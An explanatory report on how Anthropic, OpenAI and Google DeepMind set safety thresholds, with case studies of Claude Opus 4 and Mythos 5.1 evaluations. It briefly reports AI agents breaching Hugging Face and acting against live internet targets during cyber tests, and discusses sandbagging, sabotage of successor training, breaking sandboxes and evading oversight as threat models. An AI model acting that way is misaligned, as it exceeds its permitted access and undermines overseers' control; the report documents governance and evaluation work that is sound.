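# How AI developers' safety levels shape the release of more capable models

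## What a safety level is and what it was meant to do

A safety level is an AI company's rating of how dangerous a model's capabilities could be. The term can also mean the protections the company requires for a model with that rating. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each have a written policy on safety levels. Their staff test new models against thresholds, which are written descriptions of dangerous capabilities, such as being able to give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. The results influence whether the company releases the model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

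All three policies began as voluntary promises. Laws and codes in California, New York and the European Union have started to require large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk, and Anthropic (2026) traces these rules partly to the earlier promises. The companies still largely set their own thresholds, which are written for very severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for instance, leaves fraud and misinformation to a separate usage policy.

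### The model, the system and the risk that remains

The underlying model is the trained network, a very large collection of numbers (its "weights") that turns an input into an output. Somebody who opens ChatGPT or Claude is using a system that combines the model with filters that check requests and answers, monitoring, rules about who may have an account, and tools such as web search.

A car is a rough analogy. The engine is the underlying model and the finished car is the system. A manufacturer can put the same engine into a delivery van with a speed limiter and a police car without one, and these are two configurations. Capability is how fast the engine could drive the car on an empty track. The limiter, the brakes and the driving licence are safeguards. The remaining risk is the chance that somebody still gets hurt on the road, which can't be determined from the engine alone because it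 also depends on the safeguards and the driver.

An AI model's behaviour can differ widely between configurations. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026, all built on the same underlying model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant with the biology filters switched off that rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused even without the filters. A tester would have needed to see both the early unfiltered variant, to find the weakness, and the finished product, to avoid overstating what an ordinary user could get.

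OpenAI's procedure treats the three questions separately. Its staff write one report on what a model can do and another on the safeguards. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reads both, judges the remaining risk and advises the company's leaders, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. A high rating therefore does not by itself mean that OpenAI will withhold a model. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI gave an earlier model, Astra, its most dangerous rating for cybersecurity but judged the safeguards good enough for release.

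### The if-then commitment

All three policies make a conditional promise that if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place before release. Anthropic chose this form to deal with risks that did not yet exist when it wrote its policy. In September 2023, language models were mostly chat programs. Requiring the heaviest protections for all of them would have burdened harmless products, but waiting for a disaster would have meant acting too late. A conditional promise lets the company decide on protections in advance and apply them only when a model becomes capable enough to need them.

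Anthropic's 2025 text sets a threshold at which protections must increase and lists the safeguards then required. The company tests each notably more capable model to see whether it falls well short of the threshold. If Anthropic cannot show this, it treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold. This default matters a good deal because test results are often unclear, and under the opposite default a model with unclear results would have gone ahead with the weaker protections.

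To constrain a developer, the conditional also has to say what happens if X arrives before Y is ready. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment in that case, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic wrote deployment standards, which govern how people use a model, and separate security standards, which guard the model's weights against theft. The two are separate because filters, monitoring and account rules belong to the system around the model, so a thief who copies the weights gets the model without them.

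Anthropic hoped this arrangement would influence other companies and governments as well as its own staff. According to its 2026 account of the original plan, a fixed requirement would push staff to finish safeguards before a launch, and competitors might then copy the policy. Crossing a threshold would also serve as a public warning and give Anthropic evidence to take to other companies and to governments. Anthropic hoped governments would be helping by the time models reached the highest levels, where a single company probably can't protect against attacks by states.

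Anthropic judges that the first two hopes largely came true. It switched on its stronger protections for relevant models in May 2025, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the original policy. Anthropic has an obvious interest in claiming that others followed its lead, but OpenAI lends the claim some support by acknowledging, in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy. The public alarm worked much less well, which was one reason Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026.

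### Where the three scales came from

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, in the spirit of a general scheme from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic took the idea of numbered levels from biosafety. American laboratories use four levels of containment, from an open bench for harmless microbes to sealed rooms and full-body suits for Ebola. Of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, ASL-1 covered systems that pose no serious danger, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and ASL-3 covered models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined.

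The analogy with biosafety levels is useful but limited. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it will handle and can choose a suitable room in advance, whereas an AI developer has to work out what a model can do after training it.

OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December 2023 with a "Beta" version of its Preparedness Framework, which limited deployment or development according to a model's risk level. The Beta had four levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI scored each model before and after safeguards. Version 2, of April 2025, keeps only the top two levels, High and Critical, as capability thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches Critical if it opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must then have safeguards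 during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose severe risk without added safeguards. The company periodically runs "early warning" tests to detect when a model is approaching a CCL, so that it can prepare to secure the weights and limit deployment. Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "critical", whereas OpenAI uses the word only for the higher of its two.

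### Two meanings of "level" at Anthropic

In 2023, an ASL was primarily a rating of a model. "An ASL-2 model" meant one with a certain degree of dangerous capability, and the policy attached protections to each rating. In version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic applied the name to the protections instead. An "ASL Standard" became a set of technical and operational measures, and the dangerous capabilities got separately named thresholds. Some later accounts apply the newer meaning to the first policy. GovAI, for example, describes that policy's ASLs as the required mitigations.

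Biologists avoid this confusion with two scales, risk groups for microbes and biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic used one name for both models and safeguards, and even after it changed this, the numbers could mislead. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, a model that reached the threshold for automated AI research, called AI R&D-4, needed the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic also had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own.

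When Anthropic releases a model "under ASL-3", the label describes how the company protects the model, not a measured degree of danger. The model may have crossed a threshold, or Anthropic may have been unable to rule that out. Anthropic says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it remained substantially uncertain.

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer bases its recommendations on ASLs. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious map of capabilities and protections that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and regular Risk Reports on its models. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has the ASLs in an appendix of notes. The map still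 uses if-then statements, but much of what follows the "then" is now a recommendation to the industry rather than a promise by Anthropic.

### The frameworks as they stand

| Framework | Name of threshold | What triggers it | What it demands | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability threshold | A model reaches a described capability | Anthropic's own planned measures and Risk Reports; stronger protections recommended for the whole industry | 3.4 (July 2026) |
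| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | High | A significant increase in an existing route to severe harm | Safeguards before release; security controls during development | 2 (April 2025), revision under way |
| | Critical | A new route to severe harm, without ready precedent | Safeguards during development as well | |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Critical Capability Level (CCL) | A capability that may pose severe risk without safeguards | Security for the weights and limits on deployment | 3 (September 2025) |

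OpenAI's entry is the least settled. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Soon afterwards, the company found early evidence that Astra might be Critical, and on 18 August it announced changes to its safety practices. Press reports, including Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), described a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised only to "evolve" the framework so that it connects safeguards across training and deployment. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) dated most of the framework to December 2023, which understates the April 2025 revision.

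OpenAI has kept using the old framework since then, and rated Astra under it on 1 September. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. The system card it published with GPT-6.2 on 17 November again sorts capabilities into High and Critical, according to passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's similarly named Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, is a separate document that explains how the company's practices fit the new laws. OpenAI (2026) said then that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has been in force since 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

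## Choosing which harms get a level

A company assigns safety levels only for the harms it has decided to rate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rate the automation of AI research and help with biological and chemical weapons. Their lists differ on cyberattacks, manipulation and misaligned models (models that pursue goals their makers did not intend).

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy sets out its thresholds in a four-row table. OpenAI has three "Tracked Categories", each with a High and a Critical threshold. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five CCLs. It updated the September 2025 text on 17 April and introduced a lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), for harm that is significant but not severe.

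| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Two thresholds, for known and for novel weapons | High and Critical | One CCL and one TCL, which also cover nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Cyberattacks | None | High and Critical | One CCL |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two CCLs |
| Misaligned models | One threshold | None; under research | One TCL |
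| Manipulation | None | None | One exploratory CCL |

### How bad a harm has to be

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles lesser harms through its other safety work.

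Anthropic's general definition has no numbers and covers only the most serious dangers, such as a threat to humanity's existence or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense, not a legal one. One row of its table does set a threshold, counting a novel weapon only if it could cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Google DeepMind separates severe from significant harm but quantifies neither, so an outsider can't tell whether a ten-billion-dollar cyberattack would count as severe or significant.

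OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and it sets a far lower threshold for severe harm. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. An attack on hospital computers that killed 200 people would meet that definition but fall well short of the one in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore uses two definitions of severe harm, and the one behind its High and Critical ratings has a threshold dozens of times higher for deaths and hundreds of times higher for financial losses.

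### How a harm gets onto the list

OpenAI is the most explicit of the three about its criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates passes five tests:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
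- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale given above.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with so little expertise using the tools of, for example, 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

An old kind of harm can pass the "net new" test if it has become much easier to cause. For example, a computer break-in would pass if it once took an intelligence service and now takes one person with a laptop. The last test probably excludes more harms. A harm that builds up slowly, and that people could correct along the way, fails it however large the eventual total.

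OpenAI sets no threshold for nuclear weapons, although the harm they could cause is as severe as any. It puts them on a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five tests. According to its governance framework, part of the difficulty is that governments classify much of the necessary knowledge, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that anyone trying to build a weapon would also need fissile material and specialised equipment.

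The other Research Categories are long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). None has a High or Critical threshold, but they can still change how OpenAI treats a model. If a model sandbags, for example, OpenAI's testers must either overcome the problem or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

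Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a CCL as the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. In the September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) made these definitions more precise to single out the threats that warrant its most rigorous governance. Anthropic's policy has no checklist, but the company wants it to stay focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and promises to state in each Risk Report the criteria it used to choose the threats it assessed.

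### Biological and chemical weapons

The companies' lower thresholds for biology and chemistry are similar. OpenAI rates a model High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons applies to a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

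Anthropic's threshold covers the whole process of carrying out an attack, while OpenAI's covers only creating the threat. As worded, a model that could help a novice make a biological or chemical agent but not spread it might be rated High by OpenAI and still fall below Anthropic's threshold.

Google DeepMind's CCL applies to a model that, in a set of reference scenarios, helps actors with low to medium resources enough to produce additional expected harm at a severe scale. The additional harm is measured against a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines the size of a harm with its probability, so assessors need some idea of how often attempts would succeed, as well as what the model knows. The TCL concerns the same actors but requires only a material risk of attacks that do significant harm.

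A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the most dangerous class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The second is that, when connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. A model could therefore reach the threshold without inventing anything, by completing known work on its own.

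### How the wording decides the rating

Each of these thresholds depends on who gets the help, how much help they get, and what they could have done without it. Anthropic's rewrites of its threshold for novel weapons show how much those choices matter.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs". It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May, in version 3.3. Anthropic said the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern".

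The text in force since May applies to a model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Anthropic spells out what that means. A well-resourced team could use the model to do the entire job, from designing the agent to spreading it, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes pin down the vaguer words:

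- A well-resourced team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- A small number of specialists means, for instance, hundreds.
- "Otherwise" means, for instance, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Some models would be classified differently under the current text and the 2025 text, though some of the changes in wording may predate May because there was a rewrite in between. Suppose a model halves the time a state laboratory needs for each step of its work, but the laboratory still depends on a leading specialist. The model would cross the 2025 threshold, since this is arguably a substantial uplift to a state programme, but not the current one, because it has not replaced the specialist. Now suppose a second model lets a private group with a few million dollars do without the specialist. The current text clearly covers that case, while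 the 2025 text was about states.

The current wording is stricter about the amount of help and broader about who receives it. Anthropic could move a model across the threshold by changing the wording, even if the model and its test results stayed the same.

The choice of baseline can have the same effect. If a company compared each new model with last year's, every model might add only a little help and none would cross the threshold, even though the total help available had grown enormously. A fixed baseline counts all the progress made beyond it. Anthropic uses a fixed baseline of 2023 models, OpenAI uses 2021 tools, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic's baseline already includes some capable chatbots, which makes its threshold slightly harder to reach.

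In the system card for Claude Mythos and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that the model met one of its two weapons thresholds, the one for known weapons, but not the one for novel weapons, gentic.news reported. Anthropic still added protective measures for both kinds of weapon.

### Cybersecurity, and the row Anthropic does not have

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. For example, the model might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

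A model reaches Critical if, equipped with tools, it can find and develop working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Critical differs from High in the difficulty and number of the targets, the novelty of the attacks, and how little a human has to do.

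This is the only Critical threshold that OpenAI has said a model has met. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. When it settled on the rating, the company described what Astra could do "with the right tools and access". That qualification comes from the definition, which rates the model together with its tools.

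Besides the risk of crime, OpenAI tracks cybersecurity because a model that could break through sandboxes (the sealed environments in which developers test it) or switch off monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk on the list.

Google DeepMind's cyber CCL is shorter and vaguer. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The company recommends only moderately strong security for the weights of such a model. It reasons that state attackers might want to steal them, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage, so the benefits of heavier security probably don't justify the harm to innovation.

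Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity row and gives no reason for the omission. The reason may be how the policy defines catastrophic risk, since even a very expensive cyberattack may not destabilise global systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz acknowledges an argument of this kind but still finds the exclusion odd "even now" and thinks Anthropic needs to deal with cyber risk in practice.

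To a large extent Anthropic already does. Cyberattacks have no row in the table, but the risk of them decided how Anthropic released its most capable models. In April 2026 it gave its Mythos model only to a small group of major technology companies because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws (Fortune, 2026). It later held Mythos 5 back from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective.

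Cyber capability also affected the formal ratings indirectly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one cyber challenge 122 times, using several models with internet access. In ten runs the models acted against real targets on the live internet, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic had no row for cyberattacks in its ratings, so it recorded the incident under misalignment. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating.

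Anthropic assesses cyber offence in tiers in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet California's law, but not in its main policy. Readers can compare OpenAI's decision on Astra with a threshold that OpenAI published more than a year earlier. By contrast, Anthropic's main policy doesn't describe the cyber capability that would justify holding a model back, so its caution over Mythos was a one-off judgement that readers of the policy could not have predicted.

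### Automated AI research

A model that speeds up AI research harms nobody directly, but Anthropic includes this capability in its table of threats because faster progress in AI could make all the others develop very quickly. Google DeepMind also treats it as a risk factor that affects the other risks. OpenAI once rated it as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. In April 2025 it separated self-improvement from the rest of that category because it considered a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration a distinct risk that might be impossible to remedy and needed its own tests.

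Anthropic's row nominally covers research in several fields, including energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company evaluates only AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, defined as a doubling of its rate. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

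In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain, or "effective scaleup", of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer progressing at double the normal rate would achieve roughly an 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not be enough to reach that rate, because twice the input to research does not always yield twice the progress.

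In July 2026, Anthropic clarified how it would treat a case in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but other factors slow it down and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. Even a very large contribution from AI to research therefore does not meet the second test unless overall progress speeds up too. For novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic asks what a team could do without recent AI. Anthropic admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

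OpenAI's High threshold is much easier to reach. A model meets it when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if, for several months, generational improvements such as the step from its o1 model to o3 took a fifth as long as they did in 2024 (four weeks, for example).

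A developer progressing at three times its old pace because of AI could therefore have crossed Anthropic's threshold while remaining well short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ. But if one company has crossed its threshold and another has not, the first does not necessarily have the more powerful model, since the two may define their thresholds differently.

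Google DeepMind has one CCL for accelerating AI development and another for automating it. A model reaches the first when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, though the company gives no figure for "substantially". It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The company recommends stronger security for these models than for those that reach its other CCLs.

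Google DeepMind may also judge these CCLs partly from its own research progress. With weapons or cyberattacks, an outsider might put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the developer's testers did, but Google DeepMind does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

### Misaligned models

Anthropic's table lists a "Capability or usage threshold" for each risk, and the one for misaligned models combines capability and usage. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic has in mind systems used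 within AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

A company could cross this threshold without training a new model, since giving an existing one more responsibility and wider access might be enough. The row is therefore a poor fit for a rating that a company assigns once, before release.

The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent beyond its Research Categories, but OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for loss of control. At the highest tier, the model surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

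A model reaches Google DeepMind's Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL when it can discover and use relevant details of its own situation, and get around basic oversight, well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without added safeguards. Under this definition, a model can reach the level without proof that it would undermine human control. Google DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining risk, including from its own internal use of the model. If that risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

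### What the lower tier adds

A model that reaches a TCL goes through a lighter version of the process for a CCL. In both cases, Google DeepMind assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and someone with the authority to accept that risk must do so before external release. For a CCL, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind recommends a specific level of security for the weights at each CCL but not at the TCLs.

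TCLs differ from the company's "alert thresholds", which it sets slightly below each CCL to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. A TCL marks a smaller harm that deserves attention even if the model is not close to causing a worse one.

The lower tier partly addresses a weakness of single thresholds, under which a model just below the line formally counts the same as a harmless one. gentic.news argues that intermediate warning levels would tilt decisions towards caution when the evidence is unclear. Google DeepMind's lower tier still covers only weapons and misalignment, although the company may add other harms. For now, a model that made significant but less than severe cyberattacks easier would reach none of the company's thresholds.

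## Testing whether a model has reached a threshold

Testers can't let someone try to make and spread a known pathogen to see whether a model helps, so they use safer substitute tasks, such as answering virology exam questions or writing plans that specialists then mark. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together major developers, describes current practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, but methods are changing so quickly that the overview is only a snapshot.

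### From a threat to a written decision

Testers start by working out how the harm would happen. For Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), staff studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. They split each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final goal, and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. A model that automates an expensive stage makes the whole attack cheaper, so these estimates helped Google interpret its test scores.

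Evaluators then choose tasks that resemble the difficult parts. Multiple-choice questions are cheap and quick, but they measure only knowledge, and an attacker would need more than that. In longer tasks, the model works through many steps with software tools. In red teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help out of the model. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't. It comes closest to the wording of most thresholds but is the hardest to run.

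A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability unless testers have tried to bring out its full ability, a process called elicitation. According to the system card (the report a company publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's testers used, where possible, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals. They gave it search and specialist software, usually let it reason at length, and rewrote their prompts after studying its failures. A determined attacker who had stolen the weights could use much the same methods.

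The team compares each score with a cutoff set in advance, often the score of human experts on the same task. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic used cutoffs of 50% and 80%. A score below 50% was evidence that the model had not reached the threshold, a score above 80% was evidence that it had, and a score in between meant that more evaluation was needed.

Anthropic's expert reviewers then look at whether the model failed because it lacked biological knowledge, struggled with long chains of reasoning, or used the software clumsily. This matters because an attacker might fix clumsy tool use in an afternoon. Some evidence has no numerical score. For example, the red-teamers who examined Opus 4 wrote a report on whether releasing it without stronger protections would meaningfully increase the risk.

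Finally, the company records whether it has determined that the model reached the threshold. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and bases its decision on both the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. It publishes most of its reasoning in the system card, but shares some marks and scores from biological tests only with its outside testers because it considers them too sensitive to publish.

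### Ruling a threshold out

Most of the tests Anthropic ran on Opus 4 could only rule out that the model had reached a threshold. The tasks in such a test are easier than the real-world tasks the threshold describes, so a model that fails them very probably can't do those either. To establish that a model has reached a threshold, testers must show that it performs reliably on much harder tasks, which usually requires human participants.

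Rule-out tests suit a company that releases models often. If a model fails the easy tasks, staff can stop there and release it with ordinary protections. Passing proves much less, just as a top mark in a written surgery exam doesn't show that somebody can operate. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, and the company is left without evidence that they are dangerous or that they are safe.

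Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model got the stronger protections as a precaution if the company could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. Google has a formal status for the same situation, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level), and applies safeguards to models with that status. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra also began as a precaution.

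A company can take this precaution on time only if the protections already exist. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company began implementing the ASL-3 Standard when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require it. Without that head start, doubt about whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold would have forced Anthropic to either delay the model or release it with weaker protections than its policy called for.

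Once a company has applied safeguards as a precaution, it has less reason to find out whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic now says it may spend less time discussing that question when the relevant protections are already in place. This is a reasonable use of scarce experts, but it weakens the warning that thresholds were supposed to give the public, because nobody announces that a model has definitely crossed one.

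### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 protections and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. The threshold was an earlier version of today's threshold for known weapons, and it also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic focused its testing on biological weapons and relied on outside partners, including government bodies, for the other kinds.

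The central test was an uplift trial. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the required steps.

The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Uplift is a group's score divided by the control group's score, and Anthropic reported it as 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The uplift for Sonnet 3.7 in the previous round was 1.53 times, after Deloitte re-marked that round with the updated list.

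Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 or more (or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8) would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, within the acceptable range, and every participant had made at least one critical error that would have ruined the plan. Anthropic nevertheless decided that 2.53 was too close to 2.8 to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

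That caution is reasonable, because the average scores for the control and Opus 4 groups each had a margin of 13 percentage points either way. If the control group had scored 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 result would have given an uplift of about 2.9, above the lower mark. In groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could make that difference. The trial also could not have shown the fivefold uplift that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4.

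Other results were mixed. On the two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, the first above the 80% threshold and the second in the inconclusive range. Deloitte's red-teamers thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on only 17, far short of Anthropic's threshold of 27 and one fewer than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered the grading of that test unreliable.

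No single test decided the rating. Anthropic later explained that rising scores meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. It was confident that Opus 4 still fell well short of the next threshold, which concerned help for state programmes.

Leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was arguably the bolder decision. The model scored 55% and about 64% on the virology tasks, so it too fell in the range where Anthropic had said more evaluation was needed. Anthropic pointed out that the scores were below the rule-in mark, but scoring below that mark doesn't rule out that a model has reached the threshold. The better evidence for ASL-2 was the model's low uplift, along with Deloitte's view that it performed much like Sonnet 3.7.

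None of this establishes how a good written plan translates into a working weapon. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how much practical laboratory skill matters and that it used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from test scores. Ho and Berg (2025) discussed the same problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* a few weeks after the release. A written trial could overstate the danger because it leaves out the laboratory work, or understate it because a real attacker would have more than two days.

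### Mythos 5.1 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again covers two configurations of one underlying model. By September 2026, the company was rating that model against both of its weapons thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. To reach CB-2, the model would have to replace rare specialists.

Anthropic treated the model as past CB-1. In the summary, it says that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed section, however, it says that it is difficult to be fully confident about this, and that the model is generally more capable than earlier ones it had "conservatively" put in that category. So the rating is still partly precautionary, 16 months after Opus 4.

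These were the main automated tests. The first three relate to known weapons and the last two to new ones.

| Test | Preset mark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | Met for 1 of 10 |
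| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Lower: better than 75% of human participants. Upper: better than the best one | Passed the lower mark |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |

For the RNA test, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished sequences with scores for an unnamed property. The model had to work out the pattern, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Dyno had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its prediction scores were above the participants' 90th percentile, and one attempt beat the best participant.

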